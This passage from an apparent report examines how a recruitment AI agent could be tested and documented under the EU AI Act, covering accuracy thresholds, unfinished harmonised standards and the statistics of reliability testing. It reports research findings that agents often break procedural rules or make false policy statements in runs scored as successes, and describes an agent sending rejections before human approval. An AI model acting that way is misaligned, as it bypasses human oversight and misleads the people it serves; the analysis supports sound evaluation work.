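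Changing names would also miss some biases, such as a preference for candidates who have never worked part-time. Because Annex IV requires accuracy figures for particular groups, the company should also report the shortlist result separately for women and men.

The test of **messages and bookings** uses simulated email and calendar systems, in which testers can create problems. For example, they can give two applicants the same name, fill up a manager's calendar halfway through the test, or have the recruiter remove a candidate from the shortlist at the last minute. They count errors by checking the mail server and the calendars, because the agent's own summary of its work might be wrong.

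This time the company bases the threshold on the harm an error would do. A typical customer fills 50 vacancies a year, so an error rate of 1 in 100 vacancies would mean about one such error every two years. The customer also gets a daily list of rejections, and can phone a wrongly rejected candidate the next morning. The company judges this remaining risk acceptable. An authority could assess that specific judgement, and might disagree with it.

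The 99.9% figure counts individual actions instead of vacancies, so it is less strict than 1 in 100, although it looks stricter. The agent sends about 400 messages per vacancy, so one error in every thousand messages means two wrong messages for every five vacancies. "Without error" might also mean only that the software reported no fault, and an email program reports no fault when it delivers a rejection to the wrong person.

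The provider could truthfully put any of the weak claims in a dated and signed test report. An assessor who knew what to ask for could spot the missing details, but would need the underlying test records, or a new test, to find out how good the agent is.

### How well do files reflect systems?

Assessors rely heavily on the technical file. *AIReg-Bench*, a benchmark that uses technical documentation written by a language model, cites earlier research in which assessors called technical documentation the most important factor in judging compliance.

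GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, first wrote overviews of systems for eight high-risk uses, including hiring. It then planned whether and how each system would breach one of five articles of the Act, including Articles 9, 12 and 15. Finally, it wrote an excerpt from the system's technical documentation to match the plan. This produced 120 excerpts, a third of which were steered towards compliance.

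Six people with legal training then rated the excerpts on scales from 1 to 5, with three raters for each excerpt. They rated plausibility, meaning how likely the excerpt was to be realistic, consistent and typical of what a large company would give its assessor. The median plausibility rating was 4, a high probability. They also rated how likely the system was to comply with the article, and 154 of those 360 ratings were 4 or 5.

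The experts had to judge each system as described, so they did not make a mistake. But a plausible description is weak evidence that anyone ran the tests it mentions. Current models would probably write more convincing files than GPT-4.1 mini did.

The experts could also find only the breaches that the model had written into the text. A real provider may not know that its agent treats women worse, in which case it won't report this in the file.

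The experts did not compare the excerpts with genuine files, so the study's results do not show whether they could have told the two apart. The makers found that almost no genuine documentation of this kind was public.

The experts also disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.651, which the makers call moderate, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the six accounted for much of the disagreement, because one was consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. Without them, the score rose to 0.786. Disagreement was greatest over Article 10, on data, and Article 15. One excerpt, about risk management in a credit scoring system, got ratings of 1, 5 and 5. The result of a file review therefore depends partly on who does it. Setting a threshold in advance would probably help, since reviewers could at least agree on whether the reported result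 met it.

Language models can do this kind of review too. The makers tested ten, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave ratings within one point of the median expert rating for all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. Using models could make reviews cheaper, but a model that reads only the file, like a person who does the same, can't check whether the system behaves as the file describes. The makers also warn that developers could adjust their documentation until an automated reviewer approved it.

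Outsiders usually see much less than a full technical file. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, based on public sources and correspondence with the developers. For 135 of the 240 entries on safety, it found no public information. Only four of the agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, but tests of those models cannot replace tests of the agents.

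These figures describe what companies publish, which may be less than what they test. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests, and only four companies gave substantive comments when invited to correct the entries. The index covers only general-purpose agents, not specialised products like the recruitment agent. The Act will require somewhat more openness for high-risk systems. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and providers of most listed systems must submit those instructions when they register in the EU database. The test reports themselves can stay private, so an employer may see "94% accuracy" without learning how the provider measured it.

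Some companies may lack the evidence altogether. *From Obligation to Specification* combined ten expert interviews with a survey of 15 practitioners. Of those surveyed, 40% said they handled compliance in their projects with checklists, tables or wikis, and none had automated the collection of evidence. Most agreed that they lacked standard metrics and "ground truth", meaning reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with. The recruiters' panel provides such answers for the shortlist claim.

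Nine of the 15 named cost and effort as an obstacle to getting suitable data. Seven named poor labelling, and seven named poor coverage of subgroups. A provider cannot report accuracy for particular groups unless the data covers them adequately. Consent and contracts made realistic customer data hard to get. The recruitment company would have the same difficulty with old job applications, which contain personal data that the candidates supplied for another purpose.

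The survey is too small to represent companies in general, and only a third of the respondents worked in high-risk settings. It also drew on people already interested in the Act, so other organisations may well be less prepared. Almost half the respondents reported spending less than ten hours a month working out what the rules require and checking that they comply. If each application takes two minutes to read, the panel for the shortlist test would need 400 hours.

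## Relying on standards while most of them are unfinished

Because the Act contains no figure for accuracy, the recruitment company had to choose its own threshold of 16 good candidates out of 20. A harmonised standard could make such a choice easier to defend because it carries a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a system has to show that it does not conform.

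Suppose a harmonised standard for hiring systems required at least 15 out of 20. The company could point to the standard and its test results, and an authority that wanted a higher figure would have to prove that the agent broke the law anyway. Without a standard, the company can still sell the agent, but it has to justify its figure of 16 on its own, and an authority is more likely to reject its reasoning.

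Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity begins only when the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to the standard, which happens after the Commission reviews the finished text. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act, and the presumption covers only those parts. A provider that follows a standard on logging therefore gets no presumption about the quality of its agent's shortlists.

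### How the standards fell behind

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The members of both organisations are national standards bodies, which appoint experts to a joint committee on AI. The Commission now wants standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

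A timeline from the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the first deadline. Two months earlier, in February, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later described the results in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The main problems were basic and concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

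The Commission then issued a new request to match the final text of the Act and moved the deadline to August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply that same month, so even if the standards had arrived on time, providers would have had almost no time to use them.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Normally, a draft goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies and others comment on it, and then a formal vote. The organisations agreed to skip the vote if the enquiry had a positive result, and to deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

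Publishing a draft directly after a positive enquiry could affect what ends up in a standard. Suppose an equality body comments that a draft contains no test for discrimination. If the draft passes its enquiry anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the test, and the Commission would have to notice the gap in its own review. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that this faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* makes direct publication the default for its standards, as part of changes that begin at the end of 2026.

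To free up experts, the organisations had already stopped registering proposals for new work unless it directly served the Commission's request. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry. A proposal for a separate standard on AI agents would probably have had to wait.

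Legislators then postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union amending regulation dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the rules would have started to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a year later. The recitals give the late standards and guidance as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply then even if the standards are unfinished.

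The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Her underlying complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't change. People who find the Act too vague could make a similar objection, because the requirement for "an appropriate level of accuracy" will be no clearer in 2027 unless a standard explains it. But the extra time has some practical value, because no standard had any legal effect in August 2026, and under the original dates every provider of a listed system would have started without one.

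The postponement also lets more agents avoid assessment for a time. A provider that lawfully sells at least one copy of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. The recruitment company could therefore gain by releasing its agent early, although it would need a full assessment once it changed the design significantly.

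### What the first standard requires

The first finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith, dates its public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC held a formal vote that closed on 11 June, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that they adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal.

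The standard supports Article 17 of the Act. The draft that went out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers the provider's strategy for complying with the law, management responsibilities, staff competence, design and development, verification and validation, data, suppliers, system changes, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Providers that already run a quality management system, such as medical device manufacturers, can build these requirements into that system.

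At the recruitment company, following the standard might mean that a named manager approves every release, a written procedure requires tests first, and someone records each failure and checks the correction. This could prevent real harm. For example, with a working procedure for changes, the company would have caught the earlier mismatch between the version it tested and the version it was about to ship.

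In the draft, "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers, rather than how well an agent performs. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the published standard as a framework for governance, life cycle control, documentation and consistency. Two providers could both have every procedure in place even if one's agent finds 16 of the 20 best candidates and the other's finds only 8. The procedures would reveal the weaker agent's poor performance only if its provider had set a sensible threshold, and EN 18286 lets the provider choose the threshold.

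The standard therefore helps the recruitment company with one of the three checks in internal control, the check of its quality management system. The presumption does not cover whether the agent is accurate, robust or open to effective human oversight, so an authority that found the agent turning down women more often than men would not have to overcome any presumption on those points. It might find it harder to show that the company's procedures were at fault, since a company can follow reasonable procedures and still miss a bias.

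### What the drafts contain

The other standards will have to cover the system itself. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counted 35 European AI standards and related documents in development as of July 2026. Three drafts that matter for agents had reached public enquiry by then.

**Risk management.** CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers how the provider identifies hazards, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, reduces the risk and judges what remains. Its clause on testing covers test plans, testing in real-world conditions and reports. The provider must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The recruitment company would have to write down, before testing, how many misdirected rejections it could accept, but it would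 still be choosing the figure of one vacancy in 100 itself.

The draft defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that a system meets specified requirements. That evidence can come from inspection, testing or "reviewing documents". Providers can test requirements documents, design specifications and user guides as well as software, so reading a design specification for errors could count as testing. Software engineers commonly review specifications early because this can prevent expensive mistakes, but such a review doesn't show how the finished agent behaves. The Act is stricter than these definitions because Article 9 requires providers to test the system itself against thresholds they have set in advance.

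**Logging.** CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is closer to a requirement on the product. The system's logs must let an authority or provider reconstruct how it was working, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. An assessor could test this directly with the reconstruction exercise described earlier.

If the harm that could occur is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This could matter a good deal to a rejected candidate after the job has gone to someone else, because the Act's six-month minimum may be too short.

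The draft's examples of events include a change in a temperature reading, a device switching on and a drop in the accuracy of predictions. These suit an industrial monitoring system better than an agent that sends email. However, an event can be any change of state, or an expected change that does not happen. This could include a booking that the calendar program never confirmed, although the company would have to think of recording it.

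CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the cybersecurity draft, offers the most on tests. It covers attempts to corrupt the training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. It devotes a clause to verification and testing, including "red-team" tests, in which people attack the system as an outsider would. Testers also have to consider what the attacker knows. For the recruitment agent, one test could use a candidate who knows only that software will read the CV, and a harder test could use a candidate who has experimented with the same agent.

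The draft aims to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure is good enough. Its section on acceptance criteria fits on one page with the start of three other sections, so it has room to state a principle but hardly any to set thresholds for different kinds of attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify it in the technical documentation.

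None of the three drafts has a clause devoted to agents, their tools or multi-step tasks. All three repeat the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions "varying levels of autonomy". The cybersecurity draft comes closest to covering agents, with a section on threats to generative AI, including large language models. The risk management draft's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so a provider could apply it to an agent that receives messages from another company's agent.

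The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argued in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025) that legislators had not designed the Act with agents in mind, although it applies to them. The draft standards support this to some extent. A general standard can still cover an agent, and a clause written for the agents of 2025 might already be out of date. But a provider using a general standard has to work out for itself that, for instance, it must include the mail server in its tests.

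Accuracy and robustness are the subjects most closely tied to what an agent does, and their standards are at an earlier stage. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, dates the separate project on accuracy from 4 August 2026, two days after the high-risk rules would originally have applied. DIN's 2026 entry for the robustness project, under the same title, gives the same date. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the accuracy standard as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. A standard that broad is unlikely to set an accuracy figure for shortlisting candidates, but it might prescribe how a provider should choose and report one.

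| Subject | Document | Status | Tests and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026; referenced in the Official Journal October 2026 | Procedures for verification and validation; the provider sets the thresholds |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to public enquiry, May 2026 | Test plans and reports; no acceptable risk levels |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent to public enquiry, May 2026; planned publication May 2027 | Logs must allow someone to reconstruct how the system worked |
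| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 | Requirements and guidance for any sector |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 | Not yet settled |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since August 2026 | Requirements and guidance for any sector |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since August 2026 | Not yet settled |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent to public enquiry, May 2026; planned publication January 2027 | Several types of attack test; short section on acceptance criteria |

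EN 18286 took just under a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the accuracy standard would have to enter its enquiry by about mid-December 2026 to be usable when the rules for hiring apply. Skipping the formal vote could save several months, so the standard could still be ready in time. But providers need time to test their agents after reading the standard, and those that wait for it may have very little.

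### Do management standards change what companies do?

For now, the only standard a provider can rely on concerns management, so it matters whether such standards change how companies work or mainly what they write down. Two older standards, ISO 9001 on quality management and ISO 14001 on environmental management, provide useful evidence. Both require a company to set objectives, follow procedures and correct problems, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so, but neither limits how many defects its products may have or how much it may pollute.

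The best-known sceptical argument comes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors often cannot inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it, and the organisation learns to produce what auditors can check. Power described much of this as ritual, because it reassures outsiders without telling them much about the work. An audit of the recruitment company could become the same kind of ritual if the auditor confirmed that a manager had signed the test plan but nobody looked at which candidates the agent rejected.

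Some research on certified organisations supports Power. Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), a set of case studies in Canada, found that much of the activity around the standard was ceremonial. People prepared audit documents that had little to do with their daily work.

Larger comparisons are more encouraging. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 American industrial sites in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005). Sites certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified sites, even after the researchers allowed for the sites' earlier records and the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to seek certification. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions, so the finding counts directly against the idea that such audits achieve nothing.

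David Levine and Michael Toffel studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010). The companies that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. But faster sales growth is weak evidence of better products, since some customers buy only from certified suppliers.

The average can also improve while many companies change nothing. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed certified companies in China for *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006). Whether a company used the standard in daily work or only for show depended partly on what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored the company and whether they were likely to punish failure.

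Management standards can therefore do some good, but a certificate is weak evidence about a particular company and weaker evidence about a particular product. In some ways, conditions are worse for AI agents than for the companies in these studies. Every certified company had an outside auditor, whereas the recruitment company assesses itself. Potoski and Prakash could compare certificates with emissions data, but nobody collects comparable data on wrongly rejected job applicants. On the other hand, a provider that ignores Article 17 can be fined, while ISO standards are purely voluntary. If Christmann and Taylor's finding carries over, employers could do a lot to make EN 18286 effective by asking for test results before they buy.

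### Who decides what goes into the standards?

The people who write a test or threshold into a standard decide for everyone which errors matter. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the meeting minutes, and to have consultants disclose their clients.

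The European Commission replied that it did not have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Commission officials attend as observers and can warn that a draft departs from the Act, but they do not write the text. The Commission also cited a survey by the committee's group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half the members. It considered a central role for industry reasonable because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of standards.

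The survey does not fully answer the complaint. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the group asked for disclosure, and a count of members does not show who has time to write drafts. But organisations for consumers, trade unions and small businesses also take part with EU funding, and the small business organisation chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

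Access to the texts is also disputed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission holds that this applies only after the Official Journal has published a standard's reference. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have made most of the choices, and under the faster procedure a comment may not be addressed until the next version.

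The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the work of the standards organisations more transparent. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. With greater openness, job applicants and equality bodies could find out who had decided that a test was unnecessary, though the standards themselves would not become stricter.

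### What can a provider use now?

A provider can work from the drafts, which show what the experts currently expect. The recruitment company, for example, could use the cybersecurity draft to plan its attacks on the agent. But following a draft gives no presumption of conformity, and each carries a warning that it may change without notice. The logging standard, for instance, once also covered transparency and human oversight, and the risk management draft still refers to it by its older title. A company that had prepared for the older version would now have to follow three documents.

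More international standards are finished. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, and many companies may already hold a certificate for it. The Commission concluded that it could not serve for Article 17, because its aims and concept of risk differ from the Act's. For the recruitment company, a risk to the organisation might be losing a customer or a lawsuit, whereas the Act is concerned with the qualified candidate who misses out on a job. A certified company can still reuse much of its work, and the draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Portail Qualité also lists international standards in development on testing AI and on evaluating systems that process language, which may help with methods.

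Common specifications would carry more legal weight. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt these technical rules itself if the standards organisations deliver late or their work is inadequate. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption, and one that does not must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any. It preferred to support the standards organisations and was considering guidance to fill the gaps, but it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The European Union's amending regulation has since added pressure with a recital that the Commission should ensure that supporting measures are in place in due time.

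That leaves the provider's own reasoning, which the Act allows for. Article 17 requires the quality management system to set out how the provider will ensure compliance where it does not apply harmonised standards in full, or where they do not cover all the requirements. The recruitment company, for example, could include its three claims there, with their thresholds and the reasons for them.

The company could also use the checklist that the Commission uses to review standards. According to the reply to the Ombudsman, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. They should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The risk management draft may not meet some of these criteria, since it has a clause on staff competence and lets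 each provider decide what risk is acceptable. Meeting them is easier for a single company than for a committee writing for every kind of AI system, because the company knows what its agent is for and can commit to a numerical threshold and describe the test in enough detail for others to repeat it.

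## Measuring an agent's accuracy and robustness before release

The recruitment company has three claims about version 3.3 of its agent, each with a threshold. Before recording results for them in the technical file, it has to decide what to test, what counts as a failure, how often to run the agent and how much the results prove. A small change in any of these decisions can change a fail to a pass, so an assessor needs to see all of them.

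### Listing what the agent can do

The company starts by writing down, for each of the agent's six tools, an error the tool could cause, who it would harm and whether anyone could undo it.

| Tool | Possible error | Who suffers | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open applications | Skips an attached certificate | Candidate | Yes, until the rejection goes out |
| Query the personnel database | Copies an employee's salary into an email | Employee | No |
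| Write to the ranking | Puts a good candidate too low | Candidate | Yes, until the rejection goes out |
| Read calendars | Mistakes a holiday for a free day | Manager and candidate | Yes |
| Book meetings | Books two interviews at once | Manager and candidate | Usually, with some delay |
| Send email | Rejects the wrong person | Candidate | No |

None of the company's three claims covers the personnel database, so it adds a fourth, that the agent's messages never include employee data the recipient has no reason to see. An agent with more functions would need a longer list. For example, Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that hold first interviews by chat, and the provider of such an agent would have to test what it tells candidates.

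### Writing the scenarios

A scenario is a starting situation and a task. For this agent, it consists of a vacancy, a set of applications, the state of the managers' calendars and whatever the recruiter does during the run.

For normal use, the company tests the shortlist claim on real applications, because the quality of the candidates matters there and real applications show what candidates actually write. They are hard to get, and the panel of recruiters takes a long time to read them. The company tests the claim about messages and bookings on invented applications, which a language model can write by the thousand overnight. These may be tidier than real ones, but they are good enough for this claim, which only concerns whether each message reaches the right person at the right time.

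The mix of test vacancies should resemble the mix customers will use the agent for. If nine of the ten past vacancies were for office jobs, the company would learn little about how the agent performs in hiring nurses or drivers, however often it repeated the tests.

Tests for discrimination may also need data that candidates rarely provide, such as their ethnicity. The European Union's amending regulation lets providers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

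**Foreseeable misuse** includes things busy people do without bad intentions. A recruiter might approve a shortlist without opening it, upload 4,000 applications instead of 400, or use the agent to decide on internal promotions. The test scenarios should also include faults in the software around the agent.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how to create such problems systematically. They reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data that the tools returned. Most agents coped well with the faults and format changes. Many did worse when the instructions were reworded, although the latest models had generally improved a little. A test that uses only the developers' own wording could therefore overstate how well the recruitment agent will work for customers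 who write "find me the top 20" or "who should we see?"

**Hostile input** needs a different kind of test, because an attacker looks for whatever works instead of behaving like a typical user.

### What counts as a failure?

Testers can score the final outcome or the whole path that led to it. Suppose the agent sends 380 rejections, and an hour later the recruiter approves the shortlist unchanged. Every candidate got the right message, so testers who score only the outcome would find nothing wrong. They would have to score the path to see that the agent acted before the only human check on its decisions.

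In published tests, agents often break rules in runs that are scored as successes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the original test counted as successes involved a violation, such as a forbidden action or a false statement about company policy. In the shop, Mistral Large 3 completed 68% of tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking 61%, but excluding runs with violations reduced these rates to 16% for Mistral and 27% for Kimi. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score.

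Scoring the path takes more work. As *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out, an agent that operates a computer may take hundreds of steps, and each has to be judged in light of the earlier ones. Scoring the path can also penalise harmless differences, since an agent may reasonably check the calendars before it reads the applications. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally serious. The recruitment company can limit both problems by listing a few forbidden steps, such as emailing before approval, and letting the agent do the rest in any order.

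A pre-release test should report outcomes and rule violations separately. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for grading agents by fixed rules, does so but also offers a combined score, which falls to a quarter if half of the agent's actions break a rule. A combined score is convenient for ranking agents, but producing an excellent shortlist doesn't make up for leaking someone's salary. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but severe harm.

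The company also has to decide how to count runs that never finish. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives such runs no score and leaves them out of the failure rate, but reports the completion rate separately. If the recruitment agent runs out of time in 12 of 300 runs and makes an error in 3 of the others, the failure rate is about 1% without the unfinished runs and 5% with them. The company should probably count them, because when the agent stops halfway, some candidates hear nothing from the employer.

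### Who grades the runs?

An ordinary program is the cheapest reliable grader. It can check the messages on the mail server against the approved shortlist and find every one that went to the wrong person. Someone has to read the rejection emails to judge whether they are misleading, because a program cannot easily do that.

People judge slowly and do not always agree, even on simple questions. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of agents operating phones and decided whether each agent had succeeded. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time.

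Many testers now use a language model as the grader. In *ClawTrack* (2026), the model agreed with experts almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.851 versus 0.874, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found lower agreement between the model and the majority of four experts, from 0.508 to 0.725 depending on the question. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade agents that included GPT-5 itself, which might have introduced a bias, but they checked 150 randomly chosen verdicts and confirmed 134.

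A grader that is about 90% accurate is good enough to compare two agents that fail often, but much less useful for rare failures. If it wrongly flags 5% of good runs, it will report about 15 failures in 300 flawless runs, and a person will have to look at each of them. Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody looks at the runs that passed. The company therefore uses a program to check messages and bookings and a model to search for misleading wording, and has a person read everything the model flags and a random sample of the rest.

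### How many runs are enough?

The company allows errors in messages or bookings in at most 1 vacancy in 100. If the agent gets each of 20 interview bookings right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right in only 82% of vacancies. To stay within the limit when its 400 messages are also counted, it can make at most about one error in 42,000 messages and bookings. Real errors may not be independent, since the agent might correct one mistake or make another that affects all 380 rejections, so the company tests whole vacancies instead of multiplying the success rates of single steps.

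Suppose it tests the agent on 300 vacancies and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make that result less likely. Statisticians therefore give about 1% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3 divided by *n*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, where each trial is slow and expensive, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

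If the model costs 2 cents per application, a run with 400 applications costs €8, so 300 runs cost €2,400 and 3,000 runs cost €24,000. Many companies can afford that, but each further tenfold reduction in the bound multiplies the cost by ten. For the worst errors, setting a limit outside the language model is often cheaper, for example by having the email tool block all rejections until the recruiter has approved the shortlist.

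A small test can also reject a good agent. An agent that fails in 1 vacancy in 200 has half the failure rate the threshold allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the company ran 2,000 tests and allowed up to 12 failures, it could still show that the rate is below 1%, and this agent would pass about 79% of the time. The larger test costs €16,000, which may be less than the cost of delaying a good product.

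The company has to fix the threshold, the number of runs and the permitted number of failures in advance. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of vacancies has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test by luck. If the company repeats the test ten times and reports the best result, the chance rises to 40%. After correcting the agent, the company should test it on new vacancies, since the developers may have fixed only the cases they saw. The company may stop a test early if it has planned for this with a suitable statistical method. *Physical AI* describes one that reduced the number of robot trials by up to 32% without increasing the risk of error.

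### Why repeated runs prove less than they seem to

These bounds assume that the runs are independent. If the company reaches 300 runs by repeating its ten past vacancies 30 times each, the runs may not be independent, because whether the agent makes a mistake often depends on the vacancy. For example, if none of the ten has two candidates with the same name, even 30,000 runs won't show whether the agent would confuse such candidates.

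The effect depends on how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring this share with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if the task makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines the result. The table shows roughly what a test without failures would prove.

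| Test without any failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 vacancies, one run each | 1% |
| 10 vacancies, 30 runs each, correlation 0 | 1% |
| 10 vacancies, 30 runs each, correlation 0.2 | About 7% |
| 10 vacancies, 30 runs each, correlation 1 | 26% |
| 3,000 vacancies, one run each | 0.1% |

The 300 runs provide about as much information as 44 independent runs if the correlation is 0.2, and only as much as ten if it is 1. If no run fails, the company cannot calculate the correlation from its results, so the safe choice is to use 300 different vacancies.

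Even these tests can share a weakness. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they use the same setup or operator, or take place in one continuous session. Similarly, if all 300 simulated vacancies use the same calendar program, the tests will miss any error that occurs only with a different one.

The same problem affects averages. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error, which indicates how far the measured average is likely to be from the true one, was 0.025 when the paper treated all 400 runs as independent. It was 0.073, almost three times as large, when the paper correctly allowed for there being only 20 tasks. Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the part of the error that comes from the agent's inconsistency.

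Treating repeated runs as independent could decide whether the recruitment agent passes. Suppose its shortlists contain an average of 16.5 of the panel's 20 candidates, over ten vacancies with ten runs each. The standard deviation is about 1.5 candidates between vacancies and about 1 between runs of the same vacancy. If the company treats the 100 runs as independent, it can be 95% confident that the true average is at least 16.2, which is above its threshold of 16. If it correctly accounts for the runs being grouped by vacancy, the lower bound is 15.6, so it has not shown that the agent meets the threshold.

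Running the agent 100 times on each vacancy would hardly raise the lower bound. Running it once on each of 40 vacancies would raise the bound to about 16.0, with less than half the runs of the original test. But the panel would need 1,600 hours instead of 400, so the expensive part of the test is the recruiters' time.

Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether the agent treats the same candidate consistently.

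### How reliable are current agents?

In 2024, *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer service tasks, introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. Pass^k can be much lower than the average success rate. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will succeed in eight independent runs in a row only 43% of the time.

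In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They combined three models with two versions of the surrounding software and had each combination try to fix 500 known faults in computer programs, ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The score for one pass through all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. It varied even when they set the models to always choose the most likely word, because the hardware and software that run a model introduce small differences. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

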